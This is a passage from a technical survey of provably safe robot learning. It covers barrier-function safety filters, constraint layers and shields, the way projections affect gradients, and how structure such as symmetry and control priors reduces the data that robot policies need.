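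They also tested the filter on a Franka arm that poured, put a bottle on a shelf and laid down a plate. The policies had learned these skills from demonstrations alone, and the filter needed no retraining. When a stationary ball was in the way, the filter began to correct the motion between 0.9 and 2.1 seconds before the closest approach, while the distance barrier began only about 0.1 seconds before. The earlier corrections made the commands smoother, especially in pouring, where the jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) was about a quarter as large. Neither method caused a collision, so these tests show a difference in smoothness but not in safety.

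In another test, a person moved the ball into the arm's path by hand. The filter recalculated $V$ for the ball's latest position at every step, 100 times a second, and the arm avoided contact. The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes $h$ stays fixed along the predicted path. The hardware version checks only the end of the arm, so it would not detect that the elbow was about to hit something. All the tests used one obstacle at a time, and Vats and colleagues leave multiple obstacles to future work.

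## Networks that can output only safe actions

The filter that Vats and colleagues built corrects a trained policy from outside, while a constraint layer makes a similar correction inside the policy. The network computes an action, and a fixed last layer replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$, leaving it unchanged if it already does. Like the $\tanh$ limit on commanded joint angles, this guarantee holds for every setting of the weights, as long as the model inside the layer is correct.

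### Braking in front of a wall

Suppose a robot is at distance $d$ from a wall and moves towards it at speed $v$. The policy chooses the acceleration $u$ towards the wall, so a negative $u$ means braking, and the brakes can deliver at most $b$. The barrier function is again the clearance that would remain after full braking:

$$
h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.
$$

The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$, which gives

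$$
\dot h = -v - \frac{v}{b}\,u .
$$

Substituting this into $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$ and solving for $u$ yields an upper limit on the acceleration:

$$
u \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).
$$

If $d = 1$ metre, $v = 1$ metre per second and $b = 2$ metres per second squared, then $h = 0.75$. With $\gamma = 1$ the limit is $-0.5$, so the robot must brake. With $\gamma = 2$ the limit is $+1$, so it may still speed up. If the network outputs $+1.5$, the layer returns $-0.5$ in the first case and $+1$ in the second. If the network outputs $-1$, the layer changes nothing in either case.

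The constant $\gamma$ sets how early the robot has to slow down. The limit becomes negative once the distance falls below $v^2/(2b) + v/\gamma$. At 1 metre per second, that happens 1.25 metres from the wall for $\gamma = 1$, 0.75 metres for $\gamma = 2$ and 0.35 metres for $\gamma = 10$. Full braking takes 0.25 metres, so even $\gamma = 10$ leaves a margin of 0.1 metres. The proof covers all three values because full braking is allowed whenever $h \ge 0$, but it assumes that the real brakes are as strong as $b$.

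If $h$ were just the distance, its rate of change would be $-v$, which does not contain $u$, so the layer could not change that rate by correcting the action. For a robot that controls its acceleration, a distance limit has relative degree 2, meaning that one must differentiate the distance twice before the action appears.

### Finding the nearest safe action

For many robots, the action enters the equations of motion linearly, $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in the action,

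$$
A(x)\,u \ge c(x), \qquad A = \nabla h^\top g, \qquad c = -\nabla h^\top f - \gamma h ,
$$

and the allowed actions lie on one side of a flat boundary, like the allowed forces in RMP2-CLF. Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026), in *PoSafeNet*, derive a similar formula for the nearest one:

$$
\Pi(u) = u + \frac{\max(0,\; c - Au)}{\lVert A\rVert^2}\,A^\top .
$$

The correction moves an unsafe action straight to the boundary along $A^\top$ and is zero if the action is already safe. For the braking robot with $\gamma = 1$, $A = -v/b = -0.5$ and $c = v - \gamma h = 0.25$. An output of $u = 1$ violates the condition by 0.75. Dividing by $A^2 = 0.25$ gives 3, so the correction is $3 \times (-0.5) = -1.5$, and the robot executes $-0.5$, as before.

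The formula works for any non-negative $\gamma$, so Wong and colleagues learn a separate $\gamma$ for each constraint along with the network's weights. The learned values might make the robot slow or jerky, but they cannot disable the constraints.

With several constraints at once, one short formula is usually not enough, so the layer has to solve a quadratic program. It minimises the squared distance to the network's action subject to all the inequalities. In 2017 Amos and Kolter showed with OptNet how to train a network that contains such a problem as a layer. Their method differentiates the equations that the optimal solution satisfies, so it does not have to differentiate through the solver's steps. Other researchers later extended the idea to more kinds of convex problems.

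Donti and colleagues applied this kind of layer to stability in 2021. Their layer replaces the network's action with the nearest one that makes a Lyapunov function decrease under every disturbance within known bounds. BarrierNet, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2023, places barrier conditions in a quadratic program at the end of a network.

These layers are slow because they solve an optimisation problem at every control step. On a simulated navigation task of about 360 steps, Wong and colleagues measured more than 7 seconds of computing time per run for BarrierNet and 0.03 seconds for a plain network.

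### Where the gradient vanishes

An engineer can attach the same correction as a filter after training, run it during training as part of the robot's environment, or make it the last layer of the policy. For a given set of weights, the robot executes the same actions in all three cases, so the safety guarantee is the same, but the network learns differently in each.

A network trained without the correction has never experienced it, and may perform poorly once the filter starts to replace its actions. If the filter is part of the environment, the learning algorithm experiences its effects but has no information about how it works. A constraint layer makes the correction visible to the algorithm, which can differentiate through it. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out the chain rule for this case:

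$$
\frac{\partial r}{\partial u} = \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial u_{\text{safe}}} + \frac{\partial r}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial s'}{\partial u_{\text{safe}}}\right)\frac{\partial u_{\text{safe}}}{\partial u} .
$$

The executed action $u_{\text{safe}}$ affects the reward $r$ both directly and through the next state $s'$. In either case, the learning signal reaches the network's own output $u$ only through the last factor. For the nearest-action formula, with $A$ and $c$ fixed by the current state, this factor is

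$$
\frac{\partial u_{\text{safe}}}{\partial u} =
\begin{cases}
I & \text{if the action was already safe,}\\[2pt]
I - \dfrac{A^\top A}{\lVert A\rVert^2} & \text{if the layer corrected it.}
\end{cases}
$$

The second matrix removes any part of the signal that is perpendicular to the boundary. The braking robot has only one direction of action, so the matrix removes the whole signal. Outputs of $+1$, $+1.5$ and $+2$ all become $-0.5$, so the derivative is zero and the network can't learn from it to brake. A robot that moves in a plane beside a wall can still learn how fast to travel along the wall, but not to stop pushing towards it.

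A learnable $\gamma$ still receives a gradient in this situation. For the braking robot, the executed action is $b(\gamma h/v - 1)$, whose derivative with respect to $\gamma$ is $bh/v = 1.5$. Training can therefore adjust how conservative the layer is even where it cannot change the action the network proposes.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss of information "action aliasing" and shows that it remains when the filter is treated as part of the environment. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow an action. If several outputs lead to the same executed action, a perfect critic gives them all the same value, so there is no slope between them for the algorithm to follow. Real critics are imperfect, and their errors often leave some slope.

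This may explain the results Markgraf and colleagues obtained with TD3, an algorithm whose policies always choose the same action in a given state. The filter in the environment did clearly better than the layer on a quadrotor, a heating system and a navigation task, but not on a pendulum. Several training runs with the layer did not converge. They also prove that the two arrangements produce identical weight updates with A2C, an algorithm that uses stochastic policies and a critic that estimates only the values of states.

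The usual remedy is to penalise the distance between the proposed and the executed action. Researchers add this penalty to the reward when a filter in the environment corrects the action, and have added it to the network's training loss when a layer does. The penalty in the loss pushes the output back to the boundary of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues instead train an additional critic to predict future penalties, which can move the output into the interior of the set. This worked better on three of the four tasks, but not on navigation, where the best actions usually lie near the boundary.

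With the better of these two remedies, the layer always performed at least as well as the penalised filter under TD3, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. For most engineers, a filter in the training environment with a penalty is therefore a sensible starting point, and it keeps the full guarantee.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

If a network learns never to trigger its filter, the filter might seem unnecessary. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested this idea with a humanoid robot in mind, because noisy estimates of the robot's state and limited onboard computing make a filter hard to run on one. During training in simulation, they correct each action with the nearest-action formula and add a safety term to the reward:

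$$
r_{\text{cbf}} = \min(Au - c,\; 0) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u - u_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1 .
$$

The first part penalises the network by how much its proposed action $u$ violates the barrier condition. The rest falls from 0 towards $-1$ as the filter's correction grows, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly.

In the main simulation, a point robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Yang and colleagues trained policies with and without each ingredient and ran them in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the success rates.

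| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, a policy trained with the filter but no safety reward did worse than a policy that had never had a filter. The filter had caught its mistakes throughout training, so it was never trained on their consequences. The safety reward accounts for most of the improvement. In tests without the filter, policies trained with both succeeded only 0.8 percentage points more often than those trained with the reward alone, which could easily be chance in 1,000 tests. The difference grew to about 4 points when Yang and colleagues trained the policies with random disturbances to the robot's motion. The filter also prevented violations during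 training, which would matter more if training took place on a real robot.

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about time steps, since the barrier condition assumes continuous control but simulators and robots update at intervals of $\Delta t$. For a robot that controls its velocity directly, with $\alpha$ in the role of $\gamma$, any controller that meets the condition satisfies

$$
h(q_k) \ge (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)^k\, h(q_0) - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t}
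$$

after $k$ steps. Here $q_k$ is the robot's position and $\mu$ is the largest error from treating $h$ as a straight line over one step. The last term is a possible overshoot into the forbidden region, and it disappears as the steps get shorter. At a flat wall it is zero from the outset.

The theorem applies only to controllers that meet the barrier condition, and without the filter, the network may violate it. The deployed policy is therefore likely, but not guaranteed, to be safe. In the simulation, it failed in about 1 in 14 runs, compared with 1 in 100 with the filter. The theorem does not strictly cover the filtered runs either, because it requires a smooth $h$, and the distance to the nearest of several obstacles is not smooth everywhere.

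Yang and colleagues also ran policies trained with both ingredients on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, without a filter or further training. When an operator commanded the robot to walk into an obstacle, it changed its velocity and went around. For stairs, the barrier function was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without vision, using only the sensors in its own body. When its policy had been trained without the barrier terms, it caught its feet and stumbled. These runs show that the method can work on a humanoid, but Yang and colleagues give no success rates for the hardware.

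### Blending in a backup controller

Many safety filters do not look for the nearest safe action. They switch to a backup controller when the robot gets too close to the boundary. The switch is abrupt, and while the backup is in charge the executed action does not depend on the network at all, so the gradient vanishes in every direction. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the switch with a gradual blend, in a method they call AutoSafe:

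$$
\tilde u = (1 - \lambda)\,u + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1} .
$$

The backup's weight $\lambda$ grows as the safety margin $m$ shrinks from 1 well inside the safe set to 0 at its boundary. Training adjusts the sharpness $p$ of this increase along with the policy. At half the full margin, the backup has a weight of 0.38 if $p = 1$ but only 0.08 if $p = 5$. The factor $1 - \lambda$ scales both the network's gradient and the random variation that the policy uses to explore. The gradient therefore vanishes only at the boundary, and the robot experiments less where mistakes are more dangerous.

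The blend is not provably safe on its own, since a weighted average of a safe action and an unsafe one may be unsafe. Suppose the braking robot is at half its margin, the network outputs $+2$ and the backup outputs $-2$. With $p = 1$ the robot accelerates at about $+0.5$, although the barrier condition with $\gamma = 1$ would require it to brake. Cao and colleagues derive a weight that would keep the probability of an unsafe action below a chosen level, but the derivation is approximate, and they use it only as a guide to the shape of $\lambda$.

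The guarantee comes from a hard trigger that Cao and colleagues use to override the blend. If the monitor detects an imminent violation, the trigger sets $\lambda$ to 1 and the backup acts alone. In the experiments, the backup is a simple feedback controller with a Lyapunov function, used to prove that the controller keeps the system within an ellipsoid of safe states. The deployed policy retains the trigger and the backup, so the guarantee still holds, provided that the backup's model is accurate and the trigger acts before the state leaves the ellipsoid.

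AutoSafe had no violations in four simulated tasks, with five training runs on each. Its average return on a quadrotor task was 741, compared with 132 for the next best method. Its advantage on the other tasks was smaller or absent. On a blood glucose regulation task, switching abruptly to the same kind of backup scored slightly higher, also without violations. On a task with a four-legged robot, scores varied too much between runs to tell which of these two methods was better.

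A filter based on barrier functions did badly in this comparison, averaging 44 violations on a cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole) and about 17,500 on the four-legged robot. Such a filter would have had no violations if all its assumptions had held, so these figures reflect how it was set up and are weak evidence of how well barrier functions can work with an accurate model.

Cao and colleagues examined abrupt switching more closely by making the backup conflict with the task. The backup held the cart at the centre of its track, while the reward required the cart to balance the pole 10 or 20 centimetres away. With abrupt switching, the backup's interventions became less frequent at first, but stopped declining after about 20,000 steps as the critic's errors grew. With blending, the policy kept relying less on the backup. AutoSafe also learned on a physical cart-pole in three runs, with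 a small onboard computer choosing actions 50 times a second.

### Improving the backup during training

A backup that engineers design before training can be too cautious for the policy that eventually emerges. Revel, a method by Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, updates the backup as the policy learns. Its policy has the form

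$$
\pi(s) =
\begin{cases}
f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}\big(s, f(s)\big) \subseteq \phi,\\
g(s) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $f$ is a neural network and $g$ is a backup controller, or shield. A worst-case model $P^{\#}$ gives every state that could follow from an action. The set $\phi$ contains no unsafe states, and $g$ is proven to keep the system inside it. The network can act only if every possible next state lies in $\phi$, so the shield can always take over safely one step later.

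Training repeats three steps. The algorithm first trains the network to copy the current shield. It then improves the network by reinforcement learning, with the shield still in place. Finally, it looks for a new shield that imitates the improved policy and can be automatically proven safe. The shields are piecewise linear, which makes them easy to verify. The algorithm never tries to verify the network itself, which is much harder. Anderson and colleagues report that the best available tools could not verify a single network from their experiments within half an hour.

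Anderson and colleagues compared Revel on ten simulated benchmarks with DDPG, a standard algorithm that they trained with a penalty for safety violations, and CPO, which is designed for constrained learning. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety condition during training on eight of the ten benchmarks. In a cruise control task, where a car has to follow another closely, the final policies of both drove into the car ahead. A version of Revel with a fixed shield avoided the crash by slowing down early. The full version also avoided it, but closed the gap faster and slowed down later.

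Enforcing safety did not usually reduce performance much. Revel matched or beat DDPG on seven of the benchmarks and beat the fixed shield on four. The main drawback is computing time. Excluding two benchmarks with simple safety conditions, the search for new shields took 87% of the training time, and on the slowest benchmark it took nearly eight hours.

The finished policy includes the shield and the check, so Revel's guarantee holds after deployment as well as during training. The guarantee depends on the worst-case model, which Anderson and colleagues wrote by hand for each benchmark. They also used safety conditions that covered a limited period, and they did not test the method on a physical robot.

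### Certifying a network at a few points

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) needs only a simulator or a robot on which to try actions, with no hand-written model and no extra module at run time. It enforces one linear limit on the state, $Cs \le d$, where $d$ is now the value of the limit. The goal is a policy that always pushes the robot back out of a buffer just below the limit.

A network of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, divides its input space into regions and computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) in each. POLICEd RL adds a bias to every layer so that the whole buffer falls within one region. In the buffer, the action therefore always has the form $u = Ds + e$, and training can change only the matrix $D$ and the vector $e$.

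An affine function on a region with flat sides is determined by its values at the corners, so Bouvier and colleagues need to check only those. If $\dot s = f(s, u)$ describes the robot and $\mu_\theta$ is the policy, the condition at each corner $v$ is

$$
C f\big(v, \mu_\theta(v)\big) \le -2\varepsilon .
$$

The number $\varepsilon$ measures how far the real dynamics can deviate from an affine approximation in the buffer. Suppose a robot controls its velocity, its position must stay below 1 metre, the buffer covers the last 20 centimetres and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 metres per second. At 0.8 metres and at 1 metre, the robot has to back away at 0.1 metres per second or more. The affine approximation then gives a velocity of at least 0.05 metres per second away from the limit at both ends, and hence everywhere between them. Since the real velocity differs from this by at most 0.05 metres per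 second, the robot never moves towards the limit inside the buffer and so cannot cross the limit.

An ordinary network could pass the test at both ends and still drive forward in the middle, so an engineer would have to check many more points. Even checking only the corners takes more work as state variables are added, since a box-shaped buffer has 16 corners with four variables and more than a million with 20.

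A constraint layer is safe for every setting of its weights, whereas a POLICEd network has a guarantee only if training produces weights that pass the corner test. The deployed policy is then an ordinary network that needs no filter or extra computation. The proof assumes that the dynamics involve no randomness, that the robot's other state variables stay within the modelled range, and that $\varepsilon$ is not underestimated. Engineers have to estimate $\varepsilon$ from data, and a sample can miss the states where the approximation is worst. Overestimating $\varepsilon$ is safe but makes the corner test harder to pass.

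Bouvier and colleagues report that, in simulations with a seven-joint arm, the method satisfied its constraint better and collected more reward than every method they compared it with. The first version handles only limits of relative degree 1. It can bound a joint angle when the policy commands velocities, but not when the policy commands accelerations, because the joint's momentum could carry it through the buffer. A follow-up by Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, removes this restriction by using the affine region to absorb the momentum. They demonstrate it on an inverted pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing.

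### When constraints conflict

A robot with several constraints may reach a state in which no action satisfies them all. Suppose another vehicle follows close behind the braking robot, and a second barrier condition requires $u \ge 0$ to avoid a rear-end collision. The condition for the wall still requires $u \le -0.5$. The quadratic program then has no solution, so the layer cannot return an action.

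The standard fix is to add slack variables. An engineer has to choose their penalties by hand, and these determine which constraint is violated and by how much. In PoSafeNet, Wong and colleagues let the designer rank the constraints instead. The method applies the nearest-action formula for one constraint after another, with the most important one last. If the network outputs $+1$ and the wall matters more, the rear constraint leaves the action at $+1$ and the wall constraint changes it to $-0.5$. In the opposite order, the result would be 0, which violates the wall constraint. The method always produces an action that satisfies the last constraint.

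Not every pair of constraints needs a ranking. Enforcing constraint $j$ adds a positive multiple $\eta$ of $A_j^\top$ to the action, and this changes the left side of constraint $i$ by

$$
\eta\,A_i A_j^\top .
$$

If $A_i A_j^\top \ge 0$, enforcing constraint $j$ cannot undo constraint $i$. The constraints for two obstacles on the same side of a robot usually satisfy this condition, since moving the robot away from one obstacle also moves it away from the other. In the example with the wall and the vehicle, $A_i$ and $A_j$ have opposite signs, so the designer has to rank the two constraints.

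In PoSafeNet (named after "poset", short for partially ordered set), the designer specifies a partial order that ranks some pairs of constraints and leaves others unranked. The network has several output branches, each with its own proposed action and an order of constraints consistent with the ranking. The policy either selects one branch or averages the branches' outputs.

If the unranked constraints are compatible, the robot is guaranteed to violate a constraint only when a more important one requires it, so it may not satisfy every constraint. Averaging the branches preserves the ranking only under further geometric conditions.

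Wong and colleagues tested PoSafeNet in three simulations, with 100 runs each. In the first, a wheeled robot had to pass three round obstacles. BarrierNet without slack produced an action at every step in only 44% of the runs. PoSafeNet did so in every run and never hit an obstacle. DFBNet, another quadratic-program method, was equally reliable with slack, but it took 6.6 seconds of computing per run, compared with 0.3 seconds for PoSafeNet with a selected branch.

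The second simulation used a two-link arm that had to stay within its joint limits and avoid an obstacle, with the joint limits taking priority. PoSafeNet satisfied both constraints throughout. BarrierNet with slack also kept to the joint limits, but the tip of the arm entered the obstacle.

In the third task, a car drove from camera images, with collision avoidance ranked above lane keeping. A plain network crashed in 85% of runs, and BarrierNet crashed in every run when it had to enforce both constraints. PoSafeNet never crashed, but it spent 20% of the time outside its lane when it averaged its branches and 37% when it selected one. The ranking permits leaving the lane. The constraints in this task may not meet the compatibility condition, so Wong and colleagues describe PoSafeNet's safety here as empirical. A hundred independent runs without a crash would still allow a crash rate of up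 to 3% at 95% confidence.

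## How structure changes the amount of data a robot needs

A policy class can be provably safe and still need as much data as an ordinary network. Structure can reduce the data a robot needs in three main ways: by leaving fewer policies to choose from, by giving the robot useful behaviour to start with, or by stopping small mistakes from growing into large ones. These reductions differ greatly in size. Having fewer policies is the most obvious way to save data, but it often saves the least.

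### Fewer policies to choose from

Suppose an algorithm has to pick one of $N$ policies by comparing their actions with an expert's in $n$ recorded states. Each policy has a true error rate, the fraction of all states in which it chooses the wrong action, and an observed error rate in the recorded states. For any one policy, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that the true rate exceeds the observed rate by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that this happens to at least one of the $N$ policies is at most $N$ times as large. Setting that product equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

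$$
n = \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.
$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, a class of a million policies requires about 3,360 samples, and a class of a thousand requires about 1,980. Discarding 99.9% of the candidates therefore reduces the data required by only 41%. Checking a single policy to this accuracy takes about 600 samples. The formula assumes independent samples, but successive states in a demonstration are nearly identical, so a real dataset would have to be larger.

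Restricting the class can also add error that more data cannot remove. Suppose the best of the million policies errs in 2% of states, but the best of the remaining thousand errs in 10%. With 1,000 samples, the margin $\varepsilon$ is 9.2 percentage points for the large class and 7.0 for the small one. The restriction reduces the margin by about 2 points but raises the error rate of the best available policy by 8. Statisticians call the permanent error "bias" and the error that depends on which samples were drawn "variance".

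The saving is larger when structure removes weights from a network. If each weight is a 32-bit number, a network with 1,000 weights has up to $2^{32{,}000}$ settings, and the formula gives a sample size of about 4.4 million. With 100 weights, it gives about 440,000. Networks usually learn from far less data than such bounds suggest, so the ratio is more informative than the totals. A constraint layer removes no weights, so this argument is no reason to expect it to save data.

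### Knowing what depends on what

Knowing which quantities affect one another can save much more data, because a single observation then applies to many states. For example, nine machines in a ring, each either working or broken, have $2^9 = 512$ possible combinations. An algorithm that treats every combination as a separate state has to learn what happens next in all 512. If each machine's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, an algorithm that uses this fact has to learn only $2^3 = 8$ cases per machine.

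An engineer may not know these dependencies in advance. *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) measures how much of the reduction in data remains when an algorithm has to learn them from the data. Its algorithms use records of an existing policy and are designed to replace that policy only with one that is very likely to be at least as good, up to a small tolerance. One algorithm lists the possible sets of influences on each variable and drops a set once its predictions have been clearly worse than another set's.

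On a simulated stock-trading problem, the algorithm that was given the dependencies found the best policy from around 50 recorded trajectories. The algorithm that had to learn them needed 200, and the one that did not use them needed 10,000. Using the dependencies therefore saved much more data than having them beforehand.

On a task in which a taxi carries passengers, however, algorithms that learned the dependencies were slightly slower to change the existing policy than those that ignored them. The task has only four variables, and their relationships do not fit the assumed form well. All the test problems were small and had a limited number of discrete states, so the figures do not transfer directly to a robot arm. An arm's kinematics are also already known, so they do not need to be learned.

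### Symmetry

Symmetry is another way to make one observation count many times. Rotating the scene around the base of the three-link arm changes only the first joint angle, so the right joint accelerations stay the same:

$$
\pi\big(q_1 + \alpha,\ q_2,\ q_3,\ \text{scene rotated by } \alpha\big) = \pi\big(q_1,\ q_2,\ q_3,\ \text{scene}\big).
$$

An engineer can build this into a network by measuring every direction relative to the target. If the target lies at an angle $\beta$ from the horizontal, the network receives $q_1 - \beta$ and the pillar positions rotated by $-\beta$, but not $\beta$ itself. The equation then holds for every setting of the weights.

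If an ordinary network needed demonstrations for targets every 10 degrees around the base, the symmetric network would need them for only one direction, or 1/36 of the data. The saving is smaller if the pillars stay in place while the target moves, because each target direction then creates a new arrangement of target and pillars. Similarly, a robot that has practised only on the left of a room could operate on the right if its policy class included the mirror symmetry between the two sides.

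Engineers can also add rotated copies of each demonstration to the training data. This is easier, but the network then only approximates the symmetry.

Symmetry also helps policies that work from camera images. *Equivariant Diffusion Policy* (Wang, Hart and colleagues, 2024) builds symmetry under rotation about the vertical axis into a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise. Across 12 simulated manipulation tasks, its average success rate was about 22 percentage points higher than an ordinary diffusion policy's.

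A robot may lack a symmetry that its surroundings have. For example, a joint that stops at 150 degrees breaks the arm's rotational symmetry, and so does gravity if the arm is mounted on a wall.

Even an exact symmetry can exclude good policies. Suppose a robot faces a pillar directly in front of its goal, so that the scene is its own mirror image. A mirror-symmetric policy that always chooses the same action in the same state can go neither left nor right, so it either stops or hits the pillar. A policy that picks a side at random can respect the symmetry and still get past.

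### Starting from a controller that already works

Reinforcement learning results can vary widely between runs because each update relies on a limited number of trials. In the Caltech thesis *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, Richard Cheng (2021) ran the DDPG algorithm six times on a cart-pole, changing only the random seed, and one run never improved.

The thesis proposes to average the learned action $u_\theta$ with the action of a hand-designed controller, the control prior:

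$$
u = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,u_\theta + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,u_{\text{prior}} .
$$

Le, Kang and colleagues used the same kind of average to make imitation smooth. Here it reduces the randomness of learning. The prior is fixed, so all the randomness comes from $u_\theta$, and the variance of the average is $1/(1+\lambda)^2$ times that of $u_\theta$, or 4% of it when $\lambda = 4$.

Averaging can bias the action towards the prior. If $u_\theta$ were the best action, the average would still be off by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the prior's error, or 80% for $\lambda = 4$. The network can learn to compensate. For example, if the prior's action is 1 and the best action is 2, an output of 6 gives $(6 + 4)/5 = 2$. But the network has to learn this from data, and a limit on its output may prevent it. Because the network may compensate, the 80% is an upper bound on the bias, and Cheng proves a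 similar bound for stochastic policies.

Lower variance alone does not prove that learning needs less data, because smaller update steps would also reduce variance. The prior also helps because the robot tries variations of a behaviour that already works.

Cheng tested the method on three problems. The first was a cart-pole, where the prior came from a crude linear model with errors of about 60% in the masses and lengths. In the second, the algorithm controlled one car in a chain, using data from real cars on an eight-mile stretch of road, and had to save fuel without colliding. The third was a racing simulator. In all three, averaging performed better than both the prior and ordinary reinforcement learning.

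Intermediate weights generally worked best, around $\lambda = 4$ for the cart-pole and $\lambda = 5$ for the cars. Results varied widely with a small $\lambda$, and with a large one the robot stayed too close to the prior to improve much. An adaptive version, which raises $\lambda$ when the critic's recent predictions of future reward were poor and lowers it when they were accurate, did best in the racing simulator.

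On the cart-pole, Cheng also tried using the same prior in two other ways. One first trained the network to imitate the prior, and the other added a penalty to the training loss for departing from it. Both performed worse than averaging and still varied a great deal between runs.

A robust prior can also keep the system stable during training. The proof treats the learned action as a bounded disturbance that the prior has to withstand. It shows that the state converges to a region around the equilibrium and stays there. The region shrinks as $\lambda$ grows, but not to a point, because model errors account for some of its size.

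### Reinforcement learning with RMP2

A residual policy also starts from a hand-designed controller, but adds a learned correction to it instead of taking an average. In *RMP2*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of residual policy with a plain network on a simulated arm that had to reach random goals among random obstacles. All three policies learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

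- The plain network starts with random weights and outputs joint accelerations.
- The network residual adds the output of an identical network to the joint accelerations of a hand-designed RMP2 policy. That policy combines damping, a speed limit, collision avoidance and attraction to the goal.
- The RMP residual corrects only the attraction to the goal. RMP2 then combines the corrected subtask with the other hand-designed ones.

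For the RMP residual, a smaller network outputs a matrix $A_r$ and an acceleration $a_r$. If the hand-designed attraction has the desired acceleration $a_g$ and the weight matrix $M_g = LL^\top$, the corrected RMP is

$$
a = a_g + a_r, \qquad M = (L + A_r)(L + A_r)^\top .
$$

When the network outputs zeros, this is the original attraction. The weight matrix can never have a negative eigenvalue, whatever the network outputs.

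The two residuals affect obstacle avoidance differently. In the earlier single-joint example, the goal subtask (desired acceleration $+1$, weight 1) competes with a nearby obstacle ($-3$, weight 9), so the joint accelerates at $-2.6$. If a network residual adds $+4$ to the joint's acceleration, the joint accelerates towards the obstacle at $+1.4$. If an RMP residual instead adds $+4$ to the goal subtask, the joint still accelerates away from the obstacle, at $(5 - 27)/10 = -2.2$.

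The RMP residual can also override obstacle avoidance, but only by raising its own weight. With $A_r = 8$, the weight becomes 81 and the joint accelerates at $+4.2$. Close to an obstacle, the avoidance weight is very large, so the network needs a correspondingly large output to override it.

Each link of the three-link arm was 25 centimetres long. Li and colleagues trained each policy for 500 iterations of 67,312 time steps, with four random seeds. Episodes lasted up to 600 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and could end early if the arm hit something. They also trained the policies on a simulated seven-joint Franka arm.

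| Task | Plain network | Network residual | RMP residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-link arm, one pillar, small goal area | High reward, many collisions early in training | High reward, few collisions | High reward, few collisions |
| Three-link arm, three pillars, small goal area | High reward, but unsafe | Slow improvement | Similar reward to the plain network, few collisions |
| Three-link arm, three pillars, large goal area | Poor reward, many collisions | Better start, slow improvement | More than doubled its initial reward |
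| Franka arm, three balls | Struggled to learn and to avoid collisions | Slightly the highest reward | Slightly lower reward, no collisions |

In the easiest task, all three policies reached a reward of around 400 after a similar number of iterations, although the residuals prevented collisions. With three pillars and a small goal area, the plain network learned slightly faster than the others. Structure improved the reward over the plain network only in the two hardest tasks.

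A policy can collide often and still earn a high reward. Suppose a cautious policy earns 300 in every episode, while a fast one earns 400 in four episodes out of five and crashes in the fifth, earning nothing. The fast policy averages 320, so reinforcement learning favors it.

The starting behaviour matters most when the goal is far away. The reward for reaching the goal fades over a length scale of 10 centimetres, so from half a metre away it is about four millionths of its maximum. This gives a randomly initialised network almost no information about the direction of the goal, whereas the hand-designed attraction takes the arm to the goal from the first episode.

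The plain network still had some structure in its inputs. Li and colleagues used the arm's geometry to compute the vector from the tip of the arm to the goal and vectors between the arm and the obstacles, and included both kinds of vector in the inputs. A network given only joint angles and object positions might have done worse.

The study compares policies trained on the same large amount of data, so it does not show that a robot can learn from little data. Each training run on the three-link arm used about 34 million steps, or nearly five days of uninterrupted motion. The study did not use a real robot.

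The amount of data a policy needs also depends on whether an engineer treats the RMP2 algorithm as part of the policy or as part of the environment. If RMP2 is part of the policy, the learning algorithm explores joint accelerations (three for the three-link arm) but has to differentiate through RMP2 at every update. If it is part of the environment, updates are faster, but the learning algorithm explores the network's outputs. The RMP residual has six outputs, four for the matrix and two for the acceleration. Li chose the second arrangement because only one small subtask was learned. With many learned subtasks, the space to explore would be so large that putting RMP2 in the policy might be better.

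### Does the stability theorem cover the learned policies?

The collision-free record on the Franka arm does not follow from the stability theorem for RMP2. The network outputs the weight and the acceleration directly, and Li notes that this gives up guaranteed convergence to the goal. To rule out collisions, an engineer would have to show that some metric and potential satisfy the theorem's two conditions.

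The experiments do not check this and nothing in the network enforces it, so the evidence for safety is only empirical. PPO also varies the network's output at random during training, which can sometimes add energy by pushing the arm in the direction it is already moving.

The absence of collisions in the Franka runs may be strong evidence of safety under the test conditions. Li and colleagues state the length of training only for the three-link arm, but if the Franka runs were as long, each covered about 56,000 episodes without a collision. These episodes used simulated balls of known size and position, so they don't provide a collision rate for a real arm with imperfect sensors.

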